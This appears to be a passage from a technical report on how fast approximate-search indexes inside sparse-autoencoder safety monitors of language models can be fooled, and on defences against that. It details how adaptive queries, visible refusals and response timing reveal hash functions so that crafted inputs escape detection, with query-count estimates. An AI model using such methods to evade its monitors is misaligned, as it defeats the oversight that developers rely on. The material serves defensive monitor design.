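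An adaptive adversary chooses each new query using earlier answers. Those answers depend on the hash functions, so the new query is no longer independent of the hash functions. The figure δ holds only for independent queries, so it doesn't apply to this adversary.

Andoni and colleagues prove that if the adversary learns nothing about the draw from correct answers, each new query is equivalent to one fixed in advance. The guarantee then applies in every round, so the chance of a miss in Q rounds is at most Qδ. An adversary who knows the code but learns nothing about the draw is therefore no more dangerous than an oblivious one.

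The same condition applies to searches over real-valued vectors. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (Loh and Lee, 2026) describes an index whose only secret is a random rotation of the data. On queries chosen without reference to the rotation, the index fell short of its accuracy target 45 times in 4,176,000 trials. But anyone who has seen the rotation or the stored codes can make the failure probability 1. Loh and Lee point out that a query that fails once may keep failing until the operator replaces the rotation. If a monitor used such an index, someone who found an input the monitor missed could share it, and that input could work for others until the rotation was replaced.

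### How answers reveal the hash functions

Kapralov and colleagues study bit strings, where the distance between two points is the number of bits in which they differ (the *Hamming distance*). Each hash table uses k randomly chosen bits, and two points share a bucket if they agree on all k. The adversary knows the stored points and the general settings, but not which bits any table uses.

The attack targets a stored point z that is isolated, meaning every other stored point is at least 2cr bits away. As before, the search should find points within distance r and return none beyond cr. For queries within cr bits of z, the search can therefore return only z or nothing. The adversary wants a query within r bits of z for which the search returns nothing.

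For example, suppose the points have eight bits, r is 2, cr is 4, and there are two tables. Table A uses bits 1 and 4, and table B uses bits 6 and 7. The adversary starts from an exact copy of z.

1. The adversary flips bits 2, 7, 5 and 4, in that random order, and sends a query after each flip. Table B loses z at bit 7, but table A still finds it, so the search keeps returning z. At bit 4, table A loses z too and the search returns nothing.
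2. The adversary now knows that the last table to find z uses bit 4. They go back to the copy of z and flip only that bit, so table A no longer finds z.
3. From this new starting point, the adversary flips bits 3 and 6. The search returns nothing after bit 6, so the adversary discards the change to bit 3 and keeps the change to bit 6.

The final query differs from z in only two bits, yet neither table finds z. Flipping two random bits would achieve this only one time in seven. Each round of the attack leaves one more bit changed and stops at least one more table from finding z. The adversary undoes the changes that made no difference.

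With longer bit strings, the adversary can save queries by flipping many bits at once, up to distance cr, and then repeatedly halving the stretch in which the search lost z. This takes about log₂(cr) queries per round. A search with a smaller δ needs more tables, but the number of rounds grows only in proportion to log(1/δ). The theorem therefore states that the adversary needs

O(log(cr) · log(1/δ))

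queries, where O leaves out a constant factor. Random sampling needs about 1/δ.

If δ is one in a million and cr is 1,000, the two logarithms are about 20 and 10, and their product is about 200. The constants in the proof raise the total to roughly 9,000 queries, because they allow for about 220 rounds of 10 queries and an attempt succeeds only about a quarter of the time. Random sampling would take about a million queries. If the operator reduced δ to one in a trillion, random sampling would take about a trillion queries, but the adaptive attack would need only about twice as many as before.

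These figures illustrate how the two methods scale, but the theorem applies only to datasets with more than 10^14 stored points of almost 900 million bits each, far larger than any dictionary of features. The evidence for indexes of practical size comes from experiments.

### Experiments on smaller indexes

In their standard experiment, Kapralov and colleagues used 1,000 random points of 300 bits, with r = 30 and cr = 60. They set the number of tables with a parameter λ, 4 by default. The usual formulas then give 105 tables of 31 bits each. With these settings, the search misses a fixed query at distance 30 about 1.7% of the time, so random sampling would find a miss after about 60 queries.

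After 30 random flips, each table still finds z with probability 0.9^31, or about 3.8%, so on average four of the 105 tables find it. In general, this number is roughly λ. The adaptive adversary has the same 30 flips and must choose them so that those last four tables miss z too.

The attack becomes harder as the number of tables rises. With λ = 14, the search would miss a fixed query only about once in a million times, and 30 random flips would leave 14 tables that still find z. In the experiments, the success rate fell when λ was large or r was small, and the attack stopped producing misses within distance r at modest values of λ. Kapralov and colleagues suggest that raising λ may be enough to stop this type of attack. With very many tables, there may be no missed query to find. Random sampling finds a miss sooner than the adaptive method when there are very few tables, because misses are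 then so common. Between these extremes, the adaptive method was faster, and its advantage grew exponentially with λ.

They also tried the attack on three real datasets with up to 10,000 points: images of handwritten digits, records of visits to Microsoft web pages, and descriptions of mushrooms. These datasets don't necessarily contain an isolated point. The experiment also included synthetic datasets. On most of the datasets, the attack reliably got an empty answer only at distances much larger than r. An empty answer at those distances is not a miss, because LSH only guarantees finding points within r.

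The theorem implies that an operator cannot rely on δ, however small, once users can adapt their queries to the answers. But the experiments suggest that this particular attack would often fail against an index of practical size with many tables. A stronger attack might still succeed, and the standard guarantee doesn't rule one out.

### What the adversary has to see

For each query, the adversary needs to learn only whether the search returned z. In a monitor, a visible block or refusal could reveal whether the search found a particular feature. If only that feature can trigger the block, a block shows that the search found it, just as isolation ensures that any answer near z is z itself. If several related features can trigger the block, it continues until the search misses all of them, so the attack takes more work.

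Refusals are a less reliable signal than the answers in the theorem. The language model may refuse a request by itself, and the user often can't tell whether the model or the monitor refused. If the adversary misreads a response in the halving step, they end up with a change that removes no table.

If the monitor only logs its alarms, the adversary learns nothing about the hash functions, so the guarantee for fixed queries holds. That guarantee is strong protection if δ is one in a million. But at the standard experiment's δ of 1.7%, an adversary who sent 60 unrelated requests would have about a 64% chance that the search missed at least one, although they would not know which.

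Hiding the verdict also means that the monitor can't stop a harmful answer while the model is writing it.

Delaying the verdict makes the attack slower or more conspicuous, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. If the operator acts on alarms once a day, a single attempt in the example with about 220 rounds of 10 queries would take about six years, because each query depends on the answer to the one before. The adversary could cut this to about 220 days by sending every step of a round at once, up to 1,000 queries. But that would raise the total from 2,200 queries to as many as 220,000, which an operator is much more likely to notice.

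Response time can also reveal information, because a search may take longer when it finds many candidates, and the number of candidates depends on the hash functions. Andoni and colleagues protect timing information in one of their repaired algorithms. An operator who hides verdicts would also have to ensure that response times don't depend on what the search found.

### Graph indexes

Many vector databases search a graph instead of hash tables. In the graph, each stored vector has links to some of the others. The search starts at one vector, follows its links, and repeatedly moves to the unexamined vector closest to the query. It keeps a list of the L closest vectors found so far and stops when it has examined all of them. Developers usually increase L until the search finds enough of the true neighbours for a set of test queries.

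HNSW, NSG and Microsoft's DiskANN are popular graph indexes of this kind. They often beat hashing in speed tests, but they have no bound like δ for a query fixed in advance, so there is no guarantee for an adaptive adversary to break. They can also do badly on a query that nobody designed to cause trouble.

*Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (Indyk and Xu, 2023) constructs datasets that make these searches slow. The points lie on a flat plane, mostly in three dense groups. One group is fairly close to the query but has no links to the nearest neighbour, while another group further away does. Because the search always examines closer points first, it goes through the whole nearer group, a tenth of the dataset, before it reaches the further one. The standard version of DiskANN needed at least 0.1n steps to find any of the five nearest neighbours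 among n points, which is at least 100,000 steps for a million points.

Indyk and Xu also ran ten graph algorithms on their datasets with L set to 10% of the points. On average, the best of them found 42% of the five nearest neighbours and DiskANN found none. A monitor has limited time, so a search this slow would cause a miss.

Part of the problem lies in how developers build these indexes and choose where searches start. A slower way of building DiskANN considers every other point when choosing a point's links. With an index built this way, the search found the nearest neighbour in two steps, but building the index for more than 100,000 points took several hundred hours. *Adaptive entry point selection*, in which the search picks its starting point from several candidates, is a less demanding remedy. *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Adaptive Entry Point Selection* (2024) found that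 choosing among 256 candidates made DiskANN 373 times faster on these datasets.

The slower DiskANN has a proven limit on how much work a search takes, but the limit is too loose to be of much use for a feature dictionary. The bound on the work per step includes the factor (4α)^d, where α is a setting that is usually 2 and d measures how many dimensions the data effectively fills. At d = 10 this factor is already about a billion, while the GPT-2 dictionary from earlier has only 24,576 features, so even computing every feature's score would satisfy the bound.

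A newer result rules out any general repair that keeps the standard form of search. *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (Daliri, Daneshvaramoli et al., 2026) proves that for some datasets, no choice of links, starting point or stopping rule lets the search examine substantially fewer than all n points. The proof uses vectors of different lengths, all at right angles to one another. The shortest vector is then the nearest neighbour of every other vector, the second shortest is the next nearest, and so on. If the query is a copy of one stored vector, the distances to the others don't help the search find it. The search visits the vectors in the same order for every query until it reaches the match. For at least three quarters of the vectors, this takes n/4 or more distance calculations.

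The proof also covers HNSW and searches that compare vectors by angle. A feature dictionary somewhat resembles this dataset because its directions are almost at right angles. But the proof requires at least as many dimensions as vectors, and GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions for 24,576 features. It is unknown whether graph search slows down similarly on real feature dictionaries.

Daliri and colleagues show that adding artificial points that imitate hash tables gives graph search a guarantee comparable to LSH's, but only for queries fixed in advance. A graph index repaired this way would therefore have the same problem with adaptive queries.

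### Hard queries on ordinary data

Both of these results concern hard datasets, in which someone arranged the stored points to defeat the search. An adversary of a monitor can't arrange the stored points, because the developer chooses the feature dictionary. The adversary controls only the queries, and has to find ones that the search handles badly on a dataset built for another purpose. Indyk and Xu say it is an open problem whether adversarially chosen queries could cause similar failures on real data.

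Such queries already occur in ordinary use. Loh and Lee tuned several popular indexes, including HNSW, to find 99% of the 100 nearest neighbours on average. The indexes still missed at least two of the 100 for between 5% and 19% of new queries of the same kind as the stored data. When the queries were of a different kind, such as text used to search for images, and developers could tune the indexes using only the stored vectors, this share rose to between 51% and 99.6%.

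A monitor could easily run into the second case, because its stored vectors are directions for single features, while its queries are activations, each a sum of many features. A developer who tuned the index by searching for the stored features could badly misjudge its accuracy. Loh and Lee found that tuning on real queries usually brought the share of poor results back to between 4.5% and 19%, although some indexes could not reach the 99% average. A monitor's developer should therefore tune on recorded activations, but this would help less against an adversary, who can look for text whose activations are unlike the recorded ones.

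For a given average accuracy, graph indexes are more likely than some alternatives to fail badly on individual queries. *Towards Robustness* (2025) compares them with indexes that divide the data into regions and search only the most promising ones. When both kinds found about 70% of the ten nearest neighbours on average, a graph index from Zilliz found fewer than three of the ten on about 12% of queries, compared with about 4% for ScaNN, which uses regions. A few complete failures harm a monitor that looks for one dangerous feature more than many slightly incomplete results do, so average accuracy alone doesn't show how well an index suits such a monitor.

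*Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of hard queries to the links near the query. The search usually reaches the right neighbourhood, but some of the nearest points there may have no good path between them. The paper proposes adding links around past queries that went badly. It also proves that it is impractical to give every possible query well-connected surroundings, so a developer can fix the weak places that users have already run into but not all those an adversary might look for.

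### From bit strings to activations

The attack on LSH has not been adapted to activations, and several of its steps would need replacing. In Hamming space, a table uses a few separate bits, so flipping one bit can remove the table completely without changing the rest of the query. The random-hyperplane hash, which suits vectors of real numbers, uses all 768 numbers of a GPT-2 activation for every hash bit. When an adversary sees the search lose a feature, they learn only one point on the flat boundary where the hash bit changes. Locating that boundary in 768 dimensions takes about 768 points. An adversary may not need its exact position, but an attack on activations could still require many more queries per table.

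However, using real numbers and inner products doesn't make a search safe. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) examines a related method that uses inner products with random vectors to find the stored point furthest from the query. If the query lies along one of those vectors, a nearby point can have larger inner products than the furthest one. The method then fills its list of candidates with copies of the nearby point and returns the wrong answer. The proof assumes the adversary can see the random vectors and doesn't show how to infer them from answers, so it is evidence only about what happens after a leak. It also concerns the furthest point, while a monitor looks for features close to the activation.

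The more basic obstacle is that the adversary can change only the text. In the LSH attack, the adversary finds an important bit in a heavily altered query, then flips the same bit in the original. This works because the bit has the same effect on the tables in both queries. The activation a word produces depends on the rest of the text, so an edit that makes the search miss the feature in one version may have no effect in another.

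A long answer also hides the adversary's progress. If a detection on any one token raises an alarm, the verdict changes only when the search misses the feature on every token. The adversary therefore can't see that a change has made the search miss it on 49 of 50 tokens.

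## What it costs to make approximate search withstand adaptive queries

Hiding every verdict protects the hash functions but leaves the monitor unable to block anything, so algorithm theorists have looked for search algorithms whose answers can safely be revealed. Andoni and colleagues design theirs to give nearly the same answers whatever random choices it makes. The answers then reveal almost nothing about those choices, so an adversary gains little by adapting queries to them.

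This is easy when the answer is a number, because the algorithm can round it or add a little noise. But a search has to return a stored item, and noise could turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the defences for search add their randomness elsewhere.

Ordinary users need this protection too. As Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, a query can depend on earlier answers without any malice. For example, a user might innocently reword a blocked question.

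### An even choice among near features

As before, the search should return a feature within distance cr of the query whenever one lies within distance r. Several features may qualify, and in ordinary LSH the hash tables influence which one the search returns. *Sampling a Near Neighbor in High Dimensions* (Aumüller, Har-Peled and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on a dataset of people's favourite musicians. A standard LSH search returned some near neighbours about 60 times and another 360 times, when an even choice would have returned each about 100 times.

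*Fair search* returns every near neighbour with the same probability, so that similar people are treated equally, for instance in recommendations. One version works by rejection. It draws a random item from the query's buckets, counts how many of those buckets contain the item, and accepts it with a probability of one divided by that count. An item in five buckets is five times as likely to be drawn as an item in one, but only a fifth as likely to be accepted, so both are equally likely to be returned.

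Andoni and colleagues prove that fair search also withstands adaptive queries. They use enough tables that, for any fixed query, the buckets contain all its near features except with probability 1/(nQ), where n is the number of features and Q the number of queries. The answer is chosen uniformly at random from a set that depends on the query and the dictionary but not on the hash functions, so an adversary learns nothing about the hash functions from correct answers. The guarantee for fixed queries therefore holds in every round, and the chance of any failure over Q rounds is at most Q × 1/(nQ) = 1/n. The number of tables grows only with the logarithm of nQ, so this defence needs the least storage.

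The running time is about n^ρ + D, where D is the number of features within distance cr of the query divided by the number within r. D depends on the data, and it adds to the running time because the search keeps drawing and rejecting features that lie between the two distances. In tests on 10,000 image descriptors, Aumüller and colleagues found that D could easily dominate the running time at c = 2. An adversary can look for text whose activations fall in a crowded region of a monitor's dictionary, though they can't crowd the dictionary themselves.

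Fair search also returns only one feature. If 32 features are near the activation and one of them signals danger, the search returns that one on only about 1 token in 32. Over 50 such tokens, it would return the danger feature at least once about 80% of the time. A developer could fix this by putting the danger features in a separate index, so that any result is a reason for an alarm. The monitor then needs only a yes or no from the search, but the developer has to know the dangers in advance.

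### Many copies and a noisy vote

A yes-or-no answer can come from a vote, and the algorithm can safely add noise to a vote. The method uses *differential privacy*, a technique that originally protected people in a database by making published results nearly independent of any one person's record. Here the "records" are the random draws of many copies of the index. The algorithm of Andoni and colleagues has three steps:

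1. Before any queries arrive, build about √Q copies of the index, each with its own hash functions.
2. For each query, pick a small random sample of the copies and check in each whether it finds a feature within range.
3. Calculate the share of copies that found one, add a small random number, and answer yes if the total is above one half.

Each answer reveals a little about the copies in its sample. These leaks partly cancel, so the total after Q answers grows roughly with √Q instead of Q. With more copies, each is less likely to be sampled, so √Q copies keep the total leak about constant. Andoni and colleagues prove that if each copy is right at least 90% of the time on a fixed query, then with high probability at least 80% of the copies are right on every query an adaptive adversary chooses. A majority vote over the sample is then almost always right, and it takes no longer than ordinary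 hashing, apart from logarithmic factors.

To find which feature is near the query, the algorithm divides the dictionary into buckets and runs such a vote on each. When a bucket's vote is yes, the algorithm compares the query with every feature in that bucket. This exact comparison uses no hash functions, so it reveals nothing about them beyond what the votes already revealed. Smaller buckets are quicker to scan but require more votes. The best balance is n^(1/(2−ρ)) features per bucket, and the total time is of the same order. The exponent is always above 1/2, so the method takes at least √n steps however good the hashing is.

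*On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that avoids the buckets. Each sampled copy votes for all the acceptable features it finds. The algorithm adds noise to each feature's vote count and returns the feature with the highest total. The noise is around log n votes, so the highest count stands out only if the votes are not spread over too many features. Feng and colleagues therefore assume that at most s features lie within cr of any query, and sample slightly more than s · log n copies so that at least one feature gets enough votes. A developer can lower s by grouping similar features and storing only the centre of each group.

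The algorithm needs about s√Q copies, and each query takes about s · n^ρ steps. If s is as large as √Q, the algorithm has no advantage over building a fresh copy for every query, which is safe because each copy answers only one query. The bucketed method makes no assumption about the data but is slower when features are sparse.

### Concentric annuli

Another method from Andoni and colleagues can take fewer than √n steps. It adds radii between r and cr, each larger than the last by the same factor, to divide the space around the query into k rings. If at least one feature lies within r, the number of enclosed features must grow by a factor of at most n^(1/k) across some ring, because otherwise the growth over all k rings would imply more than n features. D is small at that ring, so fair search is fast there.

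The algorithm still has to choose a ring without leaking information about its hash functions. Choosing the fastest ring would leak some, because the search speed at each ring depends partly on those functions. Instead, the algorithm runs test copies on every ring, measures how often they finish within a time limit, and adds noise to the results. It then searches the first ring that passes, with a copy that was not part of the test. The test copies reintroduce the factor of √Q in storage.

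The time is n^β, where β is the larger of 1/k and the hashing exponent for the approximation factor c^(1/k), with the number of rings k chosen to make β as small as possible. Adding rings lowers 1/k but raises the hashing exponent, because each ring has a smaller approximation factor.

### An index that is right for every query

An adversary gains nothing by adapting its queries if the index works for every possible query. There are 2^d possible queries of d bits. If the chance of a miss on each is far below 1/2^d, then with high probability a random draw of the tables works for all of them. The chance of a miss shrinks exponentially as tables are added, so making it this small takes only about d times as many tables. The search can check a random sample of the tables for each query, which reduces the query time to about that of ordinary hashing.

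Activations are vectors of real numbers, so they can take infinitely many values. Andoni and colleagues handle this by placing a finite grid of marker points around each stored feature and searching from the marker nearest to the query. Searching from the marker instead of the query reduces the approximation factor, in their setting from c = 2 to an effective 1.5. With the best hashing for Euclidean distance, a search of a million features would then take about 52 steps instead of 7. Storage also grows by roughly a factor of d log d.

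This kind of guarantee holds for any number of queries. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor*, which uses the same idea for the opposite search problem, notes that the guarantee also holds if the adversary sees the random draws. Methods based on differential privacy lose their protection in that case and need periodic rebuilding. A small chance remains, for example 1%, that the draw was unlucky and some query fails. An adversary who had the tables could look for that query.

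Which approach needs less storage depends mainly on whether d or √Q is larger. Andoni and colleagues developed their √Q methods mainly for data with more than √Q dimensions. A monitor's data usually has fewer. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and √Q passes 768 after about 590,000 queries, which a busy service could reach quickly if every token is a query.

### A dictionary of one million features

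The table applies the formulas to n = 1,000,000 features and c = 2, with the best hashing for bit strings, which gives ρ = 1/(2c − 1) = 1/3. It assumes a billion queries and d = 768, and ignores constants, logarithms and the time to compare two vectors. An entry is one reference to a feature in one hash table.

| Method | Steps per query | Entries stored | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hashing | 100 | 10^8 | Queries fixed in advance |
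| Fair search | 100 + D | 10^8 | Few features between r and cr |
| Feng and colleagues | 100 × s | 3 × 10^12 × s | At most s features within cr |
| Buckets | 4,000 | 5 × 10^11 | Secret draws, limited queries |
| Concentric annuli | 1,900 | 6 × 10^13 | Secret draws, limited queries |
| Right for every query | 100 | 8 × 10^10 | Moderate number of dimensions |
| Full scan | 1,000,000 | 10^6 | Nothing |

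The bucketed method uses about 250 buckets of about 4,000 (n^0.6) features each. At c = 2, the annuli method takes half as many steps as the bucketed method but needs about 120 times the storage. At c = 10, the annuli method takes 100 steps and the bucketed method takes 1,200. The method of Feng and colleagues is faster than the bucketed method if s is below 40.

The main obstacle is the number of copies. For a billion queries √Q is about 32,000, and at four bytes per entry the bucketed index would fill two terabytes. An operator can reduce this by redrawing the hash functions more often, because the count of queries starts again with each redraw. Rebuilding then takes up more of the computation, as these figures for the bucketed method show:

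| Tokens between redraws | Copies | Memory | Rebuilding steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 6 GB | 160,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 63 GB | 16,000 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 2,000 GB | 500 |

With a redraw every million tokens, searching and rebuilding together take about 20,000 steps per token, a fiftieth of a full scan.

A monitor also needs fewer copies if it gives one verdict per exchange instead of one per token. Each sampled copy would check every token in the exchange, then cast one vote on whether it had found a danger feature. A billion tokens, split into exchanges of 1,000 tokens, would then count as a million queries and need 1,000 copies. This method is harder to apply to a monitor that can cut off an answer at any token, because users see the effect of each decision.

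All these figures leave out the proofs' enormous constants. For a billion queries and a failure parameter of 0.001, the formula of Andoni and colleagues requires 1.9 billion copies, more than one per query. In their analysis, each vote also samples about 1,100 copies, which would raise the bucketed search from 4,000 steps to 4.4 million. Larger buckets would reduce that to about half a million, still half the work of a full scan. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, but nobody has measured how small they could be here.

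The index that is correct for every query has smaller constant factors. If one table finds a near feature with probability 1/100, as ρ = 1/3 implies, about 56,000 tables are enough to cover all 768-bit queries. They would take about 220 GB, and each search would check about 1,400 of them.

Even so, c = 2 is optimistic for activations. In the earlier example, an activation is made up of 32 equally strong features, each about 80 degrees from it. With all vectors scaled to length 1, each of these features is 1.28 from the activation, while an unrelated feature at right angles is 1.41 away. If r = 1.28 and c = 2, then cr is 2.57. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so every feature in the dictionary would count as an acceptable answer and the guarantee would be worthless. To separate the near features from the unrelated ones, c would have to be at most 1.10.

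Aumüller and colleagues give an exponent for searches by inner product that shows what this does to the running time. If near features have an inner product of at least α with the query and distant ones at most β, then

ρ = (1 − α²)(1 − β²) / (1 − αβ)²

With α = 0.177 (the cosine of about 80 degrees) and β = 0, ρ is 0.97 and a search takes about 650,000 steps without any defence. At α = 0.75 (c = 2), the search takes about 420 steps. A feature with that cosine accounts for more than half of the activation's squared length. Hashing, with or without these defences, therefore saves much computation only when the monitor looks for features that dominate the activation.

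### Hashing that never misses

*Las Vegas* search algorithms never miss, but their running time is random. Ordinary LSH is a *Monte Carlo* algorithm, which has a fixed running time and a small chance of error.

*Covering LSH* (Pagh, 2015) achieves this for bit strings by choosing the tables together instead of independently. For seven-bit strings and r = 2, it uses seven tables, each of which ignores three bits and compares the other four. For each of the 21 pairs of bit positions, exactly one table ignores both bits. If the query differs from a stored string in bits 2 and 6, the table that ignores bits 2, 4 and 6 still puts both strings in the same bucket, so even an adversary who knows all seven tables can't cause a miss within distance 2.

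For any r, Pagh gives each bit position a label of r + 1 bits and makes one table for each non-zero pattern of r + 1 bits. A table ignores a position if its pattern and the position's label have an even number of 1s in common. Linear algebra guarantees that, for any r positions, at least one table ignores them all. The basic version needs 2^(r+1) − 1 tables, so it suits only small distances.

The expected time for a million features at c = 2 is about 1,000 steps under favourable settings and about 14,000 under the least favourable. Wei (2018) proves in *Optimal Las Vegas Approximate Near Neighbors in ℓp* that a search without misses can match the best ordinary hashing for a family of distances that includes Euclidean distance. In this example, that means about 100 steps. Pham and Pagh (2016) speed up the hashing in Pagh's method in *Scalability and Total Recall with Fast CoveringLSH*. In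 their experiments, their faster version was comparable to traditional hashing, and often better, for distances of up to 20 bits.

A search radius of 20 bits is too small for most activations. A developer could use random hyperplanes to turn activations into bit strings, but a feature 80 degrees from an activation would differ from it in about 44% of the bits. To keep that difference within 20 bits, the strings could be only about 45 bits long. An unrelated feature would then differ in 22 or 23 bits on average, hardly more than the 20 for the nearer feature. The conversion is also random, so it can cause misses even if the search that follows has none.

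An adversary can still attack the running time, because the expected time applies only to queries fixed in advance. Kapralov and colleagues think it entirely possible that adaptive queries could make these searches much slower on average, but they don't investigate how. The adversary would look for queries whose buckets hold many distant features, since the search has to check and reject each one. Slow responses would show the adversary that they were getting closer to such queries.

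The operator must therefore decide what the monitor does when a search takes too long. If the monitor treats an unfinished search as harmless, an adversary can cause a miss just by slowing the search down. The monitor should instead hold back the output and run the full encoder on that token. If the search is limited to 10,000 steps, the worst case for a million features is 1,010,000 steps, slightly more than a full scan.

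On Llama-3.3-70B, a full scan of a million features takes about 8 billion multiplications, or 12% of what the model uses per token. An adversary who made every search time out, forcing a full scan, would therefore add little computation. With 16 million features, each timeout would nearly triple the computation for that token, and many at once could overload the service. The operator could limit timeouts per account and, if there was no capacity left for the full scan, stop the answer instead of releasing it unchecked.

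### Defences available to a monitor now

Fair search and Fast CoveringLSH both have working implementations. In tests by Aumüller and colleagues, fair search took about ten times as long as ordinary LSH. Those tests allowed up to 10% of near neighbours to share no bucket with the query. For a million features and a billion queries, the proof of robustness requires lowering that rate to about 10^−21, which takes about 21 times as many tables. Nobody seems to have tested either program against adaptive adversaries or on activations.

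Andoni and colleagues leave a practical implementation of their methods to future work, and the algorithm of Feng and colleagues also seems not to have been implemented. For bit strings, the index that is correct for every query would be the easiest of these to build, because it is ordinary LSH with several hundred times as many tables and a random choice of which tables to check. It also suits a monitor's heavy traffic, but its weakness is that hashing works poorly on activations.

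An operator with an ordinary LSH index could redraw it often. Kapralov and colleagues' attack needs roughly 9,000 queries when the miss probability is one in a million, and each redraw forces the adversary to start again. Building one index for a million features takes about 10^8 steps. If the operator redraws after every 1,000 verdicts across all users, and each verdict covers 1,000 tokens, rebuilding adds about 100 steps per token, as much as the search itself. This is only a precaution, because no theorem rules out a better attack that succeeds within 1,000 verdicts.

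For a million features on a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, the full scan is better. It requires 12% extra computation, has no hash functions to protect, and finds weak features as reliably as dominant ones.

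## Whether more experts per input and duplicated features prevent misses

Scanning all 16 million features takes more computation than running the language model, so a monitor of that size has to skip most of its dictionary. To allow for wrong routes, a developer can store a danger feature in several experts, run several experts on each token, or do both. The monitor then misses the feature only if it runs none of the experts that hold it.

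### Copies that arise in training

About 5 to 10% of a Switch SAE's features have near-duplicates. Mudide and colleagues counted a feature as duplicated if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of any other feature, which means an angle of less than about 26 degrees. An ordinary TopK SAE of the same size had none. Duplicates were more common with more experts, and less common when each activation used more features.

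Copies arise because only one expert runs at a time. If texts about fruit, software and law go to three different experts, each expert needs its own feature for plural nouns to reconstruct its texts well. But a copy takes a place that another feature could use, so training favours it only if it helps often enough. If plural nouns make up 1% of tokens and a tenth of them go to a second expert, a copy there helps on one token in 1,000. If a danger feature occurs once in a million tokens and half of those tokens go to a second expert, a copy there helps on only one token in two million.

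The evidence that duplicates are mostly frequent features is indirect. In one test, a language model used a description of each feature to predict which texts would activate it. For Switch SAE features, it correctly picked more of the texts that activated the feature, but also wrongly picked more of those that didn't. Mudide and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards duplicating frequent features, though they did not count how many copies features had at different frequencies.

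The overlap between experts is also uneven. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts, Mudide and colleagues matched each feature in one expert with the most similar feature in another and averaged the similarities. Every pair of experts scored higher than random blocks of an ordinary SAE, which score about 0.2. Some pairs, such as experts 7 and 10, were very similar, but expert 0 had little in common with most of the others. Misrouting an input away from expert 0 would therefore lose more than misrouting one between experts 7 and 10.

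A generous assumption is that a danger feature has the same 10% chance as any other feature of having a copy. If the copy is in one of the 15 other experts and a misrouted input is equally likely to reach any of them, the substitute expert has the feature only about 0.7% of the time. Accidental copies therefore give a monitor almost no protection.

### Several experts on each input

*Beyond Redundancy* treats the copies as waste. Its Scale SAE runs several experts on each activation, which removes much of the need for copies, because a plural feature in one expert can work alongside a fruit feature in another. It processes an activation in four steps:

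1. The router picks the experts with the highest shares, for example two, four or eight of them.
2. Each of these experts scores all its features.
3. A single TopK step keeps the highest scores across all the chosen experts.
4. The decoder adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by the router's shares.

The router's weighting comes last, so a feature's score doesn't depend on how highly the router ranked its expert. A monitor can read a danger feature at full strength even if its expert ranked eighth. The monitor should read the score before the TopK step, as with an ordinary TopK SAE.

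A second technique, feature scaling, makes the features within an expert less alike. It averages the expert's encoder vectors and multiplies each vector's difference from that average by a learned factor. Suppose an expert has just two features, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0) and their cosine similarity is 0.92. Doubling the differences gives (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), with a similarity of 0.72, so they no longer count as duplicates.

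Scale SAE's headline results are 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier SAEs with experts. In the main comparison, on layer 8 of GPT-2, its error was 37 to 43% lower than the next-best design's when each activation used 32 to 128 features. All the designs scored 768 features per activation, but the largest Scale SAE also had to score 256 experts, compared with 32 for the Switch SAE. The Switch SAE did not beat a TopK SAE with only 768 features here, whereas Mudide and colleagues found that it beat a TopK SAE at equal compute. Their experts were 32 times larger, which may explain the difference, but the size of Scale SAE's advantage is uncertain.

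Most of the improvement came from adding a second expert. Versions with one expert per activation had high errors and trained unstably, while those with two or more performed about equally well. But the main comparison didn't increase coverage, which matters for a monitor. Two of 64 experts, four of 128 and eight of 256 all hold 768 of the 24,576 features, or 3.1%. Covering more of the dictionary would take more computation as well as more experts.

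A duplicate feature protects against a wrong route only if it is in a different expert from the original. Scale SAE ran eight experts for the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit. Four of the eight strongest features came from one expert and concerned plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. Two others represented Apple, the technology company, and were both in the same expert. If those two were danger features, the monitor would lose both whenever that expert didn't run.

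Removing duplicates for efficiency also removes copies that a defender might want, but a developer can use the freed space for deliberate copies. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, a duplication rate of 5 to 10% is about 1,200 to 2,500 features. If they come in pairs, removing one of each pair frees 600 to 1,200 places, enough to put 40 to 80 danger features in all 16 experts.

### How many copies are enough

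Suppose c of N experts hold the danger feature, the monitor runs m experts, and the route has nothing to do with the content. The chance of missing every copy is the number of ways to choose m experts without the feature, divided by the number of ways to choose any m experts:

miss = C(N − c, m) / C(N, m)

If four of 32 experts have a copy of the feature and four experts run per input, the miss rate is 28/32 × 27/31 × 26/30 × 25/29 ≈ 57%. Each fraction is the chance that the next expert lacks the feature if the earlier ones did. The table gives the miss rate for other combinations with 32 experts.

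| Experts that hold the feature | 1 runs | 2 run | 4 run | 8 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% | 88% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 88% | 76% | 56% |
| 4 | 88% | 76% | 57% | 30% |
| 8 | 75% | 56% | 30% | 7% |

In the table, doubling the copies helps about as much as doubling the experts that run, but copying the whole dictionary uses computation inefficiently. With four copies of every feature, each expert is four times as large, so running four of 32 experts takes 4 × 4/32, or half, of the computation of a full scan without copies. Scoring a random half of the dictionary would take the same computation and miss the danger feature 50% of the time, compared with 57% for the four-copy monitor. With eight copies and eight experts, the monitor uses twice the computation of a full scan and still misses the feature 7% of the time.

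For any route unrelated to content, the chance of finding at least one copy can't exceed the average number of copies found, cm/N, which is also the fraction of a full scan's computation that the monitor uses. Duplication is worthwhile if the developer copies only a few critical features, which hardly enlarges the experts, or if the route depends on the content.

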